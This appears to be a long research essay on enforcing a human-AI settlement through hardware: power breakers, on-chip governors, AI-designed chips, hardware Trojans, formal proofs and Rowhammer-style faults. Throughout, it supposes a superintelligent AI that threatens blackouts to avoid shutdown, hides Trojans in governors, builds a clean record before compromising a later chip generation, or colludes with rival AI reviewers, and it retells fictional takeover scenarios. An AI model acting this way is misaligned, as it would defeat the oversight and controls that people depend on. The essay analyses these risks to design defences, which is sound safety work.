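Stopping every large computer would hurt the AI more than humanity. The AI would stop running altogether, while humanity would suffer an economic disaster but probably survive. Humans could therefore still use the threat to extort concessions. The threat would be more equal if humans depended more on the machines. Humans could also give the AI control over something they cannot live without, but few would knowingly agree to that.

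Accidents would be a serious problem in any lasting arrangement. A mutual switch with a 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake each year would have a 63 per cent chance of going off by mistake within a century. To keep the risk over a century to 1 per cent, the annual chance would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

### What a switch outside the chip avoids

Whoever holds it, a switch outside the chip has one clear advantage over a governor: it works even if the chip can't be trusted. If an AI had hidden a Trojan in every processor, cutting the power with a breaker would still stop them. An ordinary factory can make a breaker from parts large enough for an inspector to see, and engineers can test it by opening it. They can also replace a suspect breaker without waiting for a new generation of chips. Much of this advantage disappears if a computer controls the breaker.

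Power controls may also keep working when chip controls fail, because the two have some different weaknesses. The essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* makes this case and adds that a site using hundreds of megawatts is hard to move because it needs land, cooling, transformers and permits.

An AI that could build new sites could leave out the kill switches, or use undeclared hardware that humans did not know to switch off. It could also generate its own electricity. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) reports that one data-centre campus in Utah is getting gas generators with a capacity of 4 gigawatts, more than the demand of Austin, Texas. Grid operators could not turn off such a site, so humans would have to cut off its fuel or get into the building.

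An AI that helped run the grid might reconnect its own supply, or threaten blackouts elsewhere if humans disconnected it. Even an honest grid operator would have to be careful because suddenly disconnecting large data centres can disturb other customers' supply. When data centres near Washington switched to backup power, lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago, according to ZURB. A breaker that has to be reset by hand would stop an AI from restoring its power remotely, unless the AI had a robot in the building that could reset it.

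## When the AI helps design the chips

A circuit breaker can stop a chip whatever the chip contains, but governors, enclosures and attestation work only if their circuits match the agreed design. AI already does much of the work of turning a specification into a circuit. If a superintelligence did most of that work, one party to the settlement would be designing the device meant to restrain it.

### From arranging blocks to designing processors

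*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that designing a leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. More than half of that money often goes to checking the design, because a single manufacturing attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars.

AI was first used in chip design to arrange a chip's parts. Google's AlphaChip does this with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It places a chip's blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and adjusts its next attempt. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Google has used it on four generations of its AI chips. AlphaChip doesn't decide what the blocks do, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes. Cadence and Synopsys, two of the largest makers of chip-design software, sell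 AI tools that search for better layouts in a similar way, and customers had completed hundreds of designs with them by 2024. Nvidia went further and used reinforcement learning to design arithmetic circuits themselves. In *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Raiman and Godil of Nvidia write that the H100's generation of chips contains nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed this way.

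Language models can do more, because engineers describe circuits in code. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is built to run AI models, and OpenAI's own models helped design it. It took nine months to go from initial design to tapeout, when a finished design goes to the foundry, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the team averaged fewer than 100 people. The models were most useful for writing circuit code. The physical layout still depended largely on human engineers and on Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*.

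In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had also improved parts of AMD's flagship AI chip by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of performance, power and area, even though AMD had already optimised those parts heavily. AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacturing, so AI-written circuits are now going into leading commercial chips as well as experimental ones.

Agents that work alone have advanced quickly too, though on much smaller chips. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025), agents designed two simple processors while engineers guided the debugging. Three months later, Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a 219-word specification, and it produced a complete processor layout in 12 hours without help. The processor is roughly as fast as a cheap Intel model from 2011, and Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed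 a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that it had run only in simulation. *CHIA* (2026) cites a follow-up in which the same company's agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. In *ChipOmni* (November 2026), an agent turned a written specification into the finished layout of a small chip with a processor, memory and connections for other devices. The chip has 224,181 logic cells, and nobody intervened after the start.

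ChipOmni's chip is tiny compared with an H100, but a governor would be small too. The signature-checking circuit that Petrie would put in each security block has 9,000 gates, and ChipOmni's chip has about 25 times that many logic cells. Agents can therefore already design circuits as large as a governor needs, although nobody has shown that they can design one that withstands a serious attacker.

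Some companies want AI to take over the whole process. Ricursive Intelligence (2025), a start-up founded by two of AlphaChip's creators, plans a loop in which AI designs chips that train better AI, which designs better chips. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026, when it had no commercial chip and had published no benchmarks, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. Co-founder Anna Goldie talks of designing a new chip in a week.

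### What people still check

People still decide what a chip is for and how its main parts fit together. Two human architects wrote the specification even for Redwood, a chip that the start-up Architect Labs describes as almost entirely AI-designed. AI then produced and tested the logic in under two weeks. Redwood has not been manufactured and runs only on a chip whose circuits users can rewire.

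Engineers also rely on conventional software for sign-off, the final checks before tapeout. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that Jalapeño went through the standard sign-off tools and that these tools have no real alternative today.

AI has begun to run some of the checks, though. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Models Boost AMD Chip Design Efficiency by 14 Percent Gains*, the models working on AMD's circuits used Synopsys tools to confirm that their rewritten code behaved like the original. Krishna and colleagues' agent reviewed its own plans and wrote its own tests, which caught faults including one that made the processor carry out instructions it should have skipped. But the agent checked its work against Spike, an existing simulator written by people, so it did not set its own standard of correctness.

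OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate design tools as an expert would. Letting an AI operate a checking tool is less dangerous than letting it write one. People can catch an AI that misreports a result by running the tool again, but if the AI wrote the tool to hide a fault, another run will give the same false result.

### Trusting the tools

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this danger in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, the program that translates human-readable code into machine instructions. An attacker makes two changes to the compiler. The first adds a secret way into the login program whenever the compiler translates it. The second adds both changes to any new copy of the compiler that it translates. The attacker can then delete both changes from the compiler's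 readable code. Anyone who reads the code for the two programs will find nothing wrong, but translating it again with the altered compiler will put the secret way in back.

Chip design uses a similar chain of translations to turn code into a layout, and the design software runs on chips that its earlier versions helped to produce. An AI that could alter that software might add a Trojan to every governor without it appearing in the code that humans read.

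Many later checks would miss a Trojan added early in the design. ChipOmni's layout broke no manufacturing rules, and a comparison with the list of gates and connections found no errors. Those tests are useful, but if the list already contained a Trojan, a faithful layout would contain it too. For the same reason, comparing finished chips with their design can expose changes made by a dishonest foundry but not a Trojan that the designer included.

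### How small a hidden change can be

King, Tucek and colleagues showed in *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008) that adding 1,341 gates to a processor could give an attacker complete control of the computer. By Petrie's conversion, that is about 6,000 transistors, or one in every 13 million of the transistors on an H100.

Some Trojans are always active, while others activate only on a certain date, after a certain count or on a particular input, so ordinary testing may never trigger this second kind. Researchers also classify Trojans by their effect, and each class would damage a settlement differently.

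| What the Trojan does | What it could mean for a settlement |
|---|---|
| Changes a function | A governor records fewer operations than the chip performed |
| Leaks information | An outsider obtains the chip's signing key |
| Denies service | Chips reserved for one side stop working |
| Speeds up wear | Tamper sensors fail years early |

Software can search a chip design for Trojans before anyone manufactures it. *FANCI* (Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan, 2013) introduced a tool that looks for wires that almost never affect a circuit's output. It flagged the Trojan in every infected design in a public test collection, and in most cases it flagged fewer than 1 per cent of all wires. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) then presented Trojans that both FANCI and another leading detector missed. More recently, *GNN4TJ* (Yasaei, Yu and Al Faruque, 2021) used machine learning and reports finding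 97 per cent of Trojans that its model had not seen in training.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a detector would catch a superintelligence, because they come mostly from Trojans that people made for research, and an AI could first test its own Trojans against every published detector. The history of FANCI suggests that a detector may keep a perfect score only until somebody designs a Trojan to evade it.

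A detector's false alarms are also much easier to handle on a small circuit. If a tool flags 1 per cent of wires, reviewers have 90 to examine on a governor with 9,000 wires, but 100 million on a chip with 10 billion.

### Designs that nobody can follow

Reviewers can judge a flagged wire only if they understand what the circuit around it is for. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced but could not fully explain. The circuit used 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. A program started with random circuits, tested them on the chip, and bred new ones from the best, with small random changes. After several thousand generations, one worked almost perfectly.

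When Adrian Thompson disabled some cells that had no wired path to the output, the circuit worked less well. Those cells apparently influenced their neighbours through some physical effect, such as the shared power supply. The circuit also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. A complete wiring diagram would not have fully explained how it worked.

Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran into a milder form of the problem in *Deep-Learning Enabled Generalized Inverse Design*. They trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal would handle radio signals, then searched for patterns with the behaviour they wanted. The resulting wireless components look almost random, and some outperform conventional designs. Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton, who led the work, said that people cannot really understand the components and that human designers still have to correct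 the AI's mistakes.

A strange chip layout is not dangerous in itself. AlphaChip once arranged components in a ring, which surprised engineers, but ordinary software could check that the wires joined the right gates. Most digital chips also avoid the effects Adrian Thompson found, because a clock gives every signal time to settle before the next step. A governor is more exposed to these effects where it depends on analogue parts, such as tamper sensors and power meters, which respond to continuous physical quantities.

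Unfamiliar logic is harder to review. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that OpenAI's models did better when they redesigned a processor from its specification than when they improved existing code. Reviewers can concentrate on the changes when a model edits a design, but they have to understand the whole design again when the model starts from scratch. If they can't explain most of the circuit, an unexplained part no longer looks suspicious.

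### Keeping the governor small and readable

The simplest defence is to let AI design the chip but not the governor. A small human team would write the governor's circuit in plain code and publish it, and both sides would examine every line.

Designing the security blocks without AI would lose very little performance. Petrie's blocks take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, so if the parties refused a 14 per cent AI improvement on them, they would lose the equivalent of 0.07 per cent of the chip. A commercial designer has little reason to use AI on the governor, even though there are good reasons to use it on the other 99.5 per cent of the chip.

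OpenTitan is one such open design for a root of trust, and its processor core, Ibex, is open to anyone. OpenAI used Ibex and one other core to test its models' design skills in 9,881 scored runs. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores. An AI could therefore offer a smaller or faster version of the governor with almost no effort, and the parties would have to keep refusing these offers.

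Even if people can understand the governor's design, it still needs reliable measurements of what a chip they can't understand is doing. Counters inside an AI-designed chip are only as trustworthy as the AI that designed them. A supervising processor like flexHEG's, with its own electricity meter, would be safer because energy use roughly limits how much hidden computation the chip can do. However, engineers would have to learn how much energy each operation takes by testing the chip, and the AI might have designed it to look less efficient in tests than it really is.

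A single processor at the chip's entrance is also easier to keep separate from the circuits the AI designs than Petrie's ten thousand scattered blocks. Each block does part of the chip's arithmetic, so the AI would have to design its circuits around all of them, and reviewers would have to examine every connection.

### Ten generations of redesign

Even a small risk of compromise adds up if the governor is redesigned with every new chip. If, for example, each redesign had an independent 5 per cent chance of introducing an undetected compromise, the chance of ten generations in a row without one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Ten generations would take seven and a half years at Jalapeño's pace of nine months per design, or ten weeks at Goldie's pace.

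| Chance of undetected compromise per redesign | All clean after 10 generations | All clean after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent |

The meaning of these figures depends on whether a compromise spreads from one generation to the next. If engineers start each generation from clean code and clean tools, the tenth still has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. But if a compromised chip runs the tools that design its successor, the compromise can persist, as the backdoor did in Ken Thompson's compiler. The tenth generation is then sound only if all the earlier ones were, which lowers its chance to 60 per cent.

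The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If the AI improves faster than its reviewers and the chance of an undetected compromise rises by five percentage points with each generation, from 5 per cent to 50, the chance of ten clean generations is 3 per cent. If the reviewers improve faster and the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance is 90 per cent.

Independence fails completely if the AI has one method that reviewers can never detect. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that such a method exists and no other risk. The chance of ten clean generations is then 95 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if each generation carried a separate 5 per cent risk. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, the AI can compromise any generation it chooses. It might leave the first nine alone to earn trust, so a long clean record would be poor evidence about the tenth.

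The parties can avoid most of the accumulated risk by freezing the governor's design for decades, because they would then take the 5 per cent risk once instead of ten times. They would still have to connect the old governor to each new chip. If each connection carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of ten sound generations would be 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or 86 per cent.

Freezing a design has drawbacks. New chips may move data faster than an old governor can inspect it, and a mathematical discovery may break a signature scheme that looks safe today, as happened with HAWK. The AI would also have decades to study a design that nobody could change. Freezing therefore suits the parts with the simplest jobs, such as checking a one-time authentication code or cutting a power line. A processor that has to interpret the work of each new kind of chip would probably need redesigning.

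### Comparing independent tools

When the governor does have to change, designers can look for tampering by using tools from different makers. David Wheeler developed a method like this for compilers in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from another maker, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. The final program should match, bit for bit, the one that the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. If they differ, the engineer has reason to suspect a hidden alteration.

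The comparison is harder for chips because two uncompromised design tools will usually turn the same code into different arrangements of gates. Engineers therefore have to prove mathematically that the two circuits behave identically for every input, which is much more practical for a small governor than for a whole AI chip.

Another option is to put three separately designed governors on each chip and follow the majority. If each governor has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised in each generation, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7 per cent. The chance that the majority stays sound for ten generations is then 93 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single governor.

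But separate teams often make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 people independently write a program from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Multiple programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

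True independence is harder still because a few firms dominate the market for chip-design tools. If programmers at all of those firms used the same AI model to write their software, buying tools from three companies would give little extra protection. A settlement might have to preserve tools from before the AI became capable, along with old computers to run them. These tools would probably be too slow for designing a modern AI chip, but they could be good enough for a circuit of 9,000 gates.

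### Rival AIs as reviewers

Human reviewers may not keep up with a superintelligence, so another proposal is to have rival AIs examine each other's designs. An AI from a competing developer might notice a Trojan that no person could see, and would have no obvious incentive to hide it.

Rival models can share blind spots, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of hidden changes and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of the changes get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5 per cent do.

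The AIs might also collude. Suppose a settlement gives humans half of all resources and two AIs a quarter each. The first AI hides a Trojan and offers the second half of everything if it stays quiet. If the plot fails, both get nothing. The second AI would expect to gain by agreeing if it thinks the plot has more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

Humans could promise the cheater's quarter to whoever reports the cheating. The reporter would then be guaranteed half, which an equal split of the proceeds could not beat. If the cheater raised its offer to 70 per cent, the plot would still need a 71 per cent chance of success to be worth joining. A reward could therefore make collusion much less attractive, if the second AI believed humans would keep their promise. This is the original commitment problem again, and the device that should guarantee the reward is the one under review. A large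 reward would also tempt an AI to plant a Trojan in its rival's work and then report it.

### Two fictional treaties

Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine this kind of collusion. They show how even sound hardware could fail to protect humans, though as fiction they are not evidence that such collusion would happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an arms race between the United States and China. In one of its two endings, each country's superintelligence helps negotiate a peace. Both countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, and their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only that successor. They bring the new chips into service gradually and at the same pace, so that neither country can gain much by backing out halfway.

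These precautions protect each country from the other. But the two AIs have been working together, and the successor pursues their goals instead of those of humans. It eventually wipes out humanity. Each government had relied on its own AI to detect tricks by the other side, and neither had an adviser that wasn't part of the plot.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a bargain that comes closer to a real settlement. Two AIs with goals of their own, Agent-4 and Deep-2, could do enormous damage but would probably lose a war against the United States and its AI, Elara-3, which is loyal to humans. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of America and its allies. They then design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division, along with a public arms-control treaty,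 which is the only part of the deal most governments know about.

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories make new chips that can run only that program. The AIs expect this to take nearly a year. Until the new chips are ready, the parties shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips. Inspectors later fit the large clusters with tamper-resistant devices that show whether anyone is training an AI. According to the scenario, these temporary measures succeed only because people had invested in them beforehand.

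The division holds, and the AIs eventually take their shares of space. But the chips determine only which program runs, and that program, an AI with goals, enforces the division. The three AIs can trust it because they designed it, though even they are not entirely sure they gave it the right goals. Many world leaders wrongly trust it too, and in the scenario Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government, which had signed the treaty. To protect themselves, those leaders would have had to verify Consensus-1's motives as well as the circuits it ran on. A hardware guarantor had appealed mainly because it was supposed to make verifying motives unnecessary.

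## Whether mathematical proof can secure the hardware

Humans could accept a chip design they did not understand, from an AI they did not trust, if a mathematical proof showed that the design obeyed the agreed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that such proofs are the only way to control AI more capable than people. Their case is strongest for small circuits such as governors. But a proof applies to a description of a circuit, so it may not protect the physical chip that an AI would attack.

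### Why an untrusted AI could supply the proof

The argument starts from the premise that an AI, however capable, cannot do what is provably impossible. If no sequence of inputs can push a circuit past its limit, the AI cannot find one that does.

The next premise is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about a trillion strings of 40 symbols. If the proof could be split into two halves of 20 symbols and each half searched for separately, there would be only about two million strings to search, which is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be good at finding proofs. Checking a proof requires no search. The checker for Metamath, one system for formal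 proofs, has 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

The AI, the least trusted party, can therefore do the hardest work. Humans write a specification, a precise statement of what the circuit must and must not do. The AI designs the circuit and finds a proof that the circuit meets the specification, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write everything except the checker, and help humans look for gaps in the specification. Stanford University's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the same division of labour, in which a person checks the short, readable statement and a machine checks the long argument for it.

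With this method, the parties might not have to keep AI away from the governor's design. If the AI hid a Trojan that let the chip exceed its limit, the theorem would be false and the AI could not prove it. But the AI could still prove the theorem if the Trojan did something the specification doesn't cover, such as leaking a key.

The checker also needs protection. Both sides can read its 300 lines, but it depends on other software and a processor, and an AI might have altered either one, as Ken Thompson's attacker altered the compiler. The two sides could write several checkers and run them on unrelated machines, including old ones. Comparing checkers is easier than comparing chip-design tools, because checkers that haven't been tampered with should always give the same result for the same proof.

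### Contracts that hardware enforces

Tegmark and Omohundro define a provable contract as a set of formal rules checked by secure hardware before it acts. Provably compliant hardware operates under such a contract. For example, an AI chip might refuse to run any program without a proof that the program meets the chip's rules. A provable meta-contract governs how people may create or change other contracts, perhaps by fixing a voting procedure.

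Such a device would make breaking the rules impossible instead of punishing violations afterwards. A settlement needs this kind of enforcement once nobody can punish the AI.

Meta-contracts could also stop humans from using a governor's keys to break a promise to an AI. If humans had promised an AI a quarter of all computing power, they might approve new firmware that dropped that allocation. Under a meta-contract, the governor would reject any firmware that lacked a proof that it preserved the allocation, however many people had signed it. The AI would then have less need for a veto, and without one it could not block urgent repairs.

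Turing's result does not rule this out, because the governor does not have to determine whether new firmware has the required property. It only checks the proof supplied with the firmware, and it rejects any firmware without a valid proof, including some harmless programs whose authors could not find one. The difficulty is defining the property exactly, perhaps decades before the firmware arrives.

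### A counter that must never pass its limit

Suppose a chip may perform 200 operations and must then stop. A real limit would be much higher, but the logic would be the same. The governor keeps a count, c, in a register that can hold numbers from 0 to 255. When a program requests k more operations, the governor adds k to c. If the result is at most 200, the governor allows the operations and stores the new count. Otherwise, it rejects the request.

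A designer might ask for a proof that the count c never exceeds 200. The proof is easy, because the count starts at 0 and each request either leaves it unchanged or replaces it with a number the governor has just found to be at most 200.

This proof is valid, but the governor does not work. If the count is 190 and a program requests 100 more operations, the sum is 290, which does not fit in the register. The register drops 256 and keeps 34. Since 34 is below 200, the governor allows the request. The chip has now performed 290 operations, although the count never passed the limit.

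The designer asked for the wrong property. Let N be the number of operations the governor has actually allowed. The requirement should be that N ≤ 200 after every possible sequence of requests. Nobody can prove this for the first circuit, because it is false. It becomes true if the governor allows a request only when k ≤ 200 − c, which it can calculate without overflowing the register. The proof has three steps:

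- At the start, N and c are both 0.
- If N = c ≤ 200 and the governor refuses a request, neither number changes.
- If N = c ≤ 200 and the governor allows a request, then c + k ≤ 200. The new count fits in the register, and N and c both become c + k.

So N never exceeds 200, however many requests arrive. Testing could not establish this. There are 2⁸⁰ possible sequences of just ten requests, each between 0 and 255, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

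The proof still assumes that the chip performs only the operations the governor allows, that programs cannot understate k, that nobody resets the counter, and that the register keeps its value between requests. If the count is 200 and a fault changes its highest bit from 1 to 0, the count becomes 72 and the governor allows another 128 operations. The proof also does not cover whether the factory built this circuit or whether 200 operations are safe.

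### Whether a missing proof means a flaw

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that a device must be unsafe if no proof of its safety is possible. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A safety property that can't be proved must therefore fail in at least one such situation. Since computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

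Given a complete description of a finite machine, an engineer could in principle list every state that the machine can reach. If none of them breaks the rule, the list is a proof, and otherwise it contains a violation. But an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory have about 2 to the power of 640 billion possible states, far too many to check, so failing to find a proof is very weak evidence that none exists.

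A physical device can be safe even when its safety can't be proved from the axioms that describe it. Suppose the axioms describe the counter but omit that it starts at 0. Safety then can't be proved, because a counter that started at the wrong value would also fit the axioms. Yet every counter the factory makes might start at 0, in which case the proof is missing only because the description is incomplete.

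The opposite mistake, adopting a false axiom, is more dangerous. If the axioms include that registers never change by themselves, a proof of safety exists even if real registers sometimes do.

In cryptography, no one can prove that a thief without the private key will never produce a valid signature, because the thief might guess one. A valid signature exists, but finding it might take 2¹⁹² steps. A useful theorem would therefore have to assume a limit on the attacker's computing power and, for public-key signatures, that forgery is hard. One-time authentication codes are better suited to this kind of proof, because the attacker's chance of success is at most 1/p at any computing speed.

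Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that hardware is a problem, and their list of unsolved challenges includes developing a theory that measures how far a physical system can depart from its mathematical description and turns that error into practical limits on the system's behaviour. Without such a theory, their argument covers the design of a governor but not the physical device built from it.

### When the model does not match the silicon

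Critics have focused on this gap. Nora Ammann, who defends the broader approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, considers the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the two most substantive.

Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. In one of his examples, engineers used formal methods to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but their results did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. He adds that people would need intensive, continuing inspections to know that the machine in front of them was the one in the proof. Relying on inspections removes much of a proof's appeal, since anyone can check a proof without trusting its author, but hardware inspectors may share blind spots that an AI can exploit.

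In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Any two of these can fail to match. In the example of the counter, the overflow went unnoticed because the specification did not capture the desired property, while the changed bit made reality differ from the implementation.

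Hatfield-Dodds mainly criticizes the broader plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. He says this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather examine particular threats directly. He adds that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. This is a strong objection to proving that an AI is safe, but a much weaker one to proving that a 9,000-gate governor counts correctly.

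Omohundro replies to such objections in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024). He accepts that any security proof holds only against a specified class of attackers, but for the most important infrastructure he would have that class include every attacker that obeys the laws of physics. Tegmark sets the same standard in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, where "provable" means that physics makes the harm impossible.

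Omohundro also points out that a proof can put bounds on a device's behaviour without predicting it exactly. Suppose a register stores a 1 as one volt and reads anything above 0.6 volts as a 1. If no disturbance can lower the voltage by more than 0.3 volts, the voltage will stay at or above 0.7 volts, so the register will always read the 1 correctly.

This answer works well for simple parts, but the bounds can become too loose to be useful when many parts interact. In Omohundro's own example, x is between 0 and 1, and a method that bounds each term separately finds only that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. More sophisticated provers can track how terms are related, but this can require much more computation.

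Someone also has to justify the figure of 0.3 volts against a superintelligence. Omohundro warns that an adversary might act on a deeper level of physics than the model describes. For instance, an engineer's model of a steel beam may fail if somebody has tampered with the steel. Omohundro would therefore include possible weaknesses of the model's assumptions in the model itself. Humans can include only the weaknesses they know about, and the AI may know of others.

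Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a simpler test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock should be far easier to model than a chip. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that the test would not succeed. To win, Goldhaber needs someone to verify a design and make at least three copies by the end of 2026, and experts to try and fail to pick the lock by the end of 2027. He later put his chances below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started. That suggests people have done little work on physical proofs, but it isn't evidence that such proofs are impossible.

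### Memory faults that correct logic allows

A device can fail even when its logic is correct. Most computer memory, for example, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. In a fault called Rowhammer, activity in some memory cells disturbs the charge in their neighbours, changing bits without any program writing to them. Omohundro notes that the problem gets worse as memory becomes denser.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI. The researchers caused only eight bit changes on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation model. But a single change could ruin an AI model, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Changing one bit in the exponent of one of the model's numbers cut the model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent.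 In a common 16-bit format, changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536. One of the three researchers was an undergraduate, so finding the fault did not take the resources of a state.

Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Error correction stopped the original attack, but not a later one called GPUThor. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers, warned that GPUThor overwhelms the correction by changing several bits at once. Researchers used it to disable protected processors and to gain the highest level of access to a computer, although properly isolating the computer's main memory can block or limit that access. They demonstrated bit changes on four workstation models. The notice does not list the H100, which uses a different type of memory, among the affected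 chips.

A proof about error correction might show, for example, that the circuit restores the right data whenever at most one bit in a block has changed. GPUThor violated that one-bit assumption, but the proof could still be valid.

Rowhammer is especially worrying for a settlement because an AI can carry out the attack just by running programs on the chip, without touching the hardware or influencing its design. A governor should therefore keep its counts in separate circuits, away from any memory that the AI's programs use.

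Omohundro sees Rowhammer as a reason to use formal methods more. He would model the physics of the memory, identify every pattern of use that causes faults, and rewrite programs to avoid those patterns. This could work well against a fault that engineers already understand, but it would not have helped before anyone knew Rowhammer existed.

### Physical limits without a definition of harm

Some physical limits are much simpler to state. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes limiting an AI's speed, force and reach directly, whatever its software does. The paper compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which responds to current, not persuasion.

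Young turns to physical limits because he thinks no specification of harm can be complete. He treats the truth about what is harmful as an uncertain quantity O, with H(O) bits of information, and the specification as I. His theorem is that the information they share, I(O;I), is always less than H(O). For example, if half of all actions are harmful, knowing whether an action is harmful provides one bit of information. A specification that is right 90 per cent of the time, for harmful and harmless actions alike, provides only about 0.53 bits.

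The theorem depends on Young's assumption that harm is ambiguous and external to the AI. Standard information theory alone shows only that a specification cannot contain more information than H(O), so the theorem will not persuade someone who thinks people could define harm completely. But a settlement does not have to resolve that disagreement if its devices limit physical quantities.

Young's work is still in progress and mainly concerns robots, but a limit on electricity would apply the same idea to chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. A breaker that held a site to 70 kilowatts would therefore limit it to about 100 H100s running at full power, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32 years. If an AI designed chips 100 times as efficient, the same run would take 116 days. The breaker would still enforce the agreed limit on power, but that limit would no longer restrict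 computation as much as the parties intended.

### What AI provers had achieved by 2026

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, AI could not yet prove programs correct well enough for their plan. People had written such proofs, but extremely slowly. For example, the proof for seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years.

AI has since become much better at finding proofs. Stanford University notes that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by proving theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The October 2026 AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Fortnow describes also came with a Lean proof. Such systems can therefore probably prove that a 9,000-gate governor meets its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification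 into mainstream software engineering. Amazon's cloud business already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what. A governor that checks permissions has a similar job. ARIA, a British research funding agency, moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to formal-methods tools, partly because AI was advancing faster than it had expected.

Chipmakers have long used formal methods. Intel gave researchers multimillion-dollar grants in the 1990s after a division error in its Pentium processor. In 2026, OpenAI's models used checking tools to confirm that the AMD circuits they had rewritten behaved like the originals. But Omohundro notes that chip companies have concentrated on digital logic, which leaves out many physical attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a backdoor that researchers built around a hidden capacitor, an analogue part that a proof about digital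 logic would not cover.

| What has to be true | What an AI prover can contribute |
|---|---|
| The governor's circuit meets its specification | A complete proof, if the circuit is small |
| The specification matches what the parties agreed | Examples of unexpected behaviour, but people must judge them |
| The physical assumptions hold | Their consequences, but only measurement can test them |
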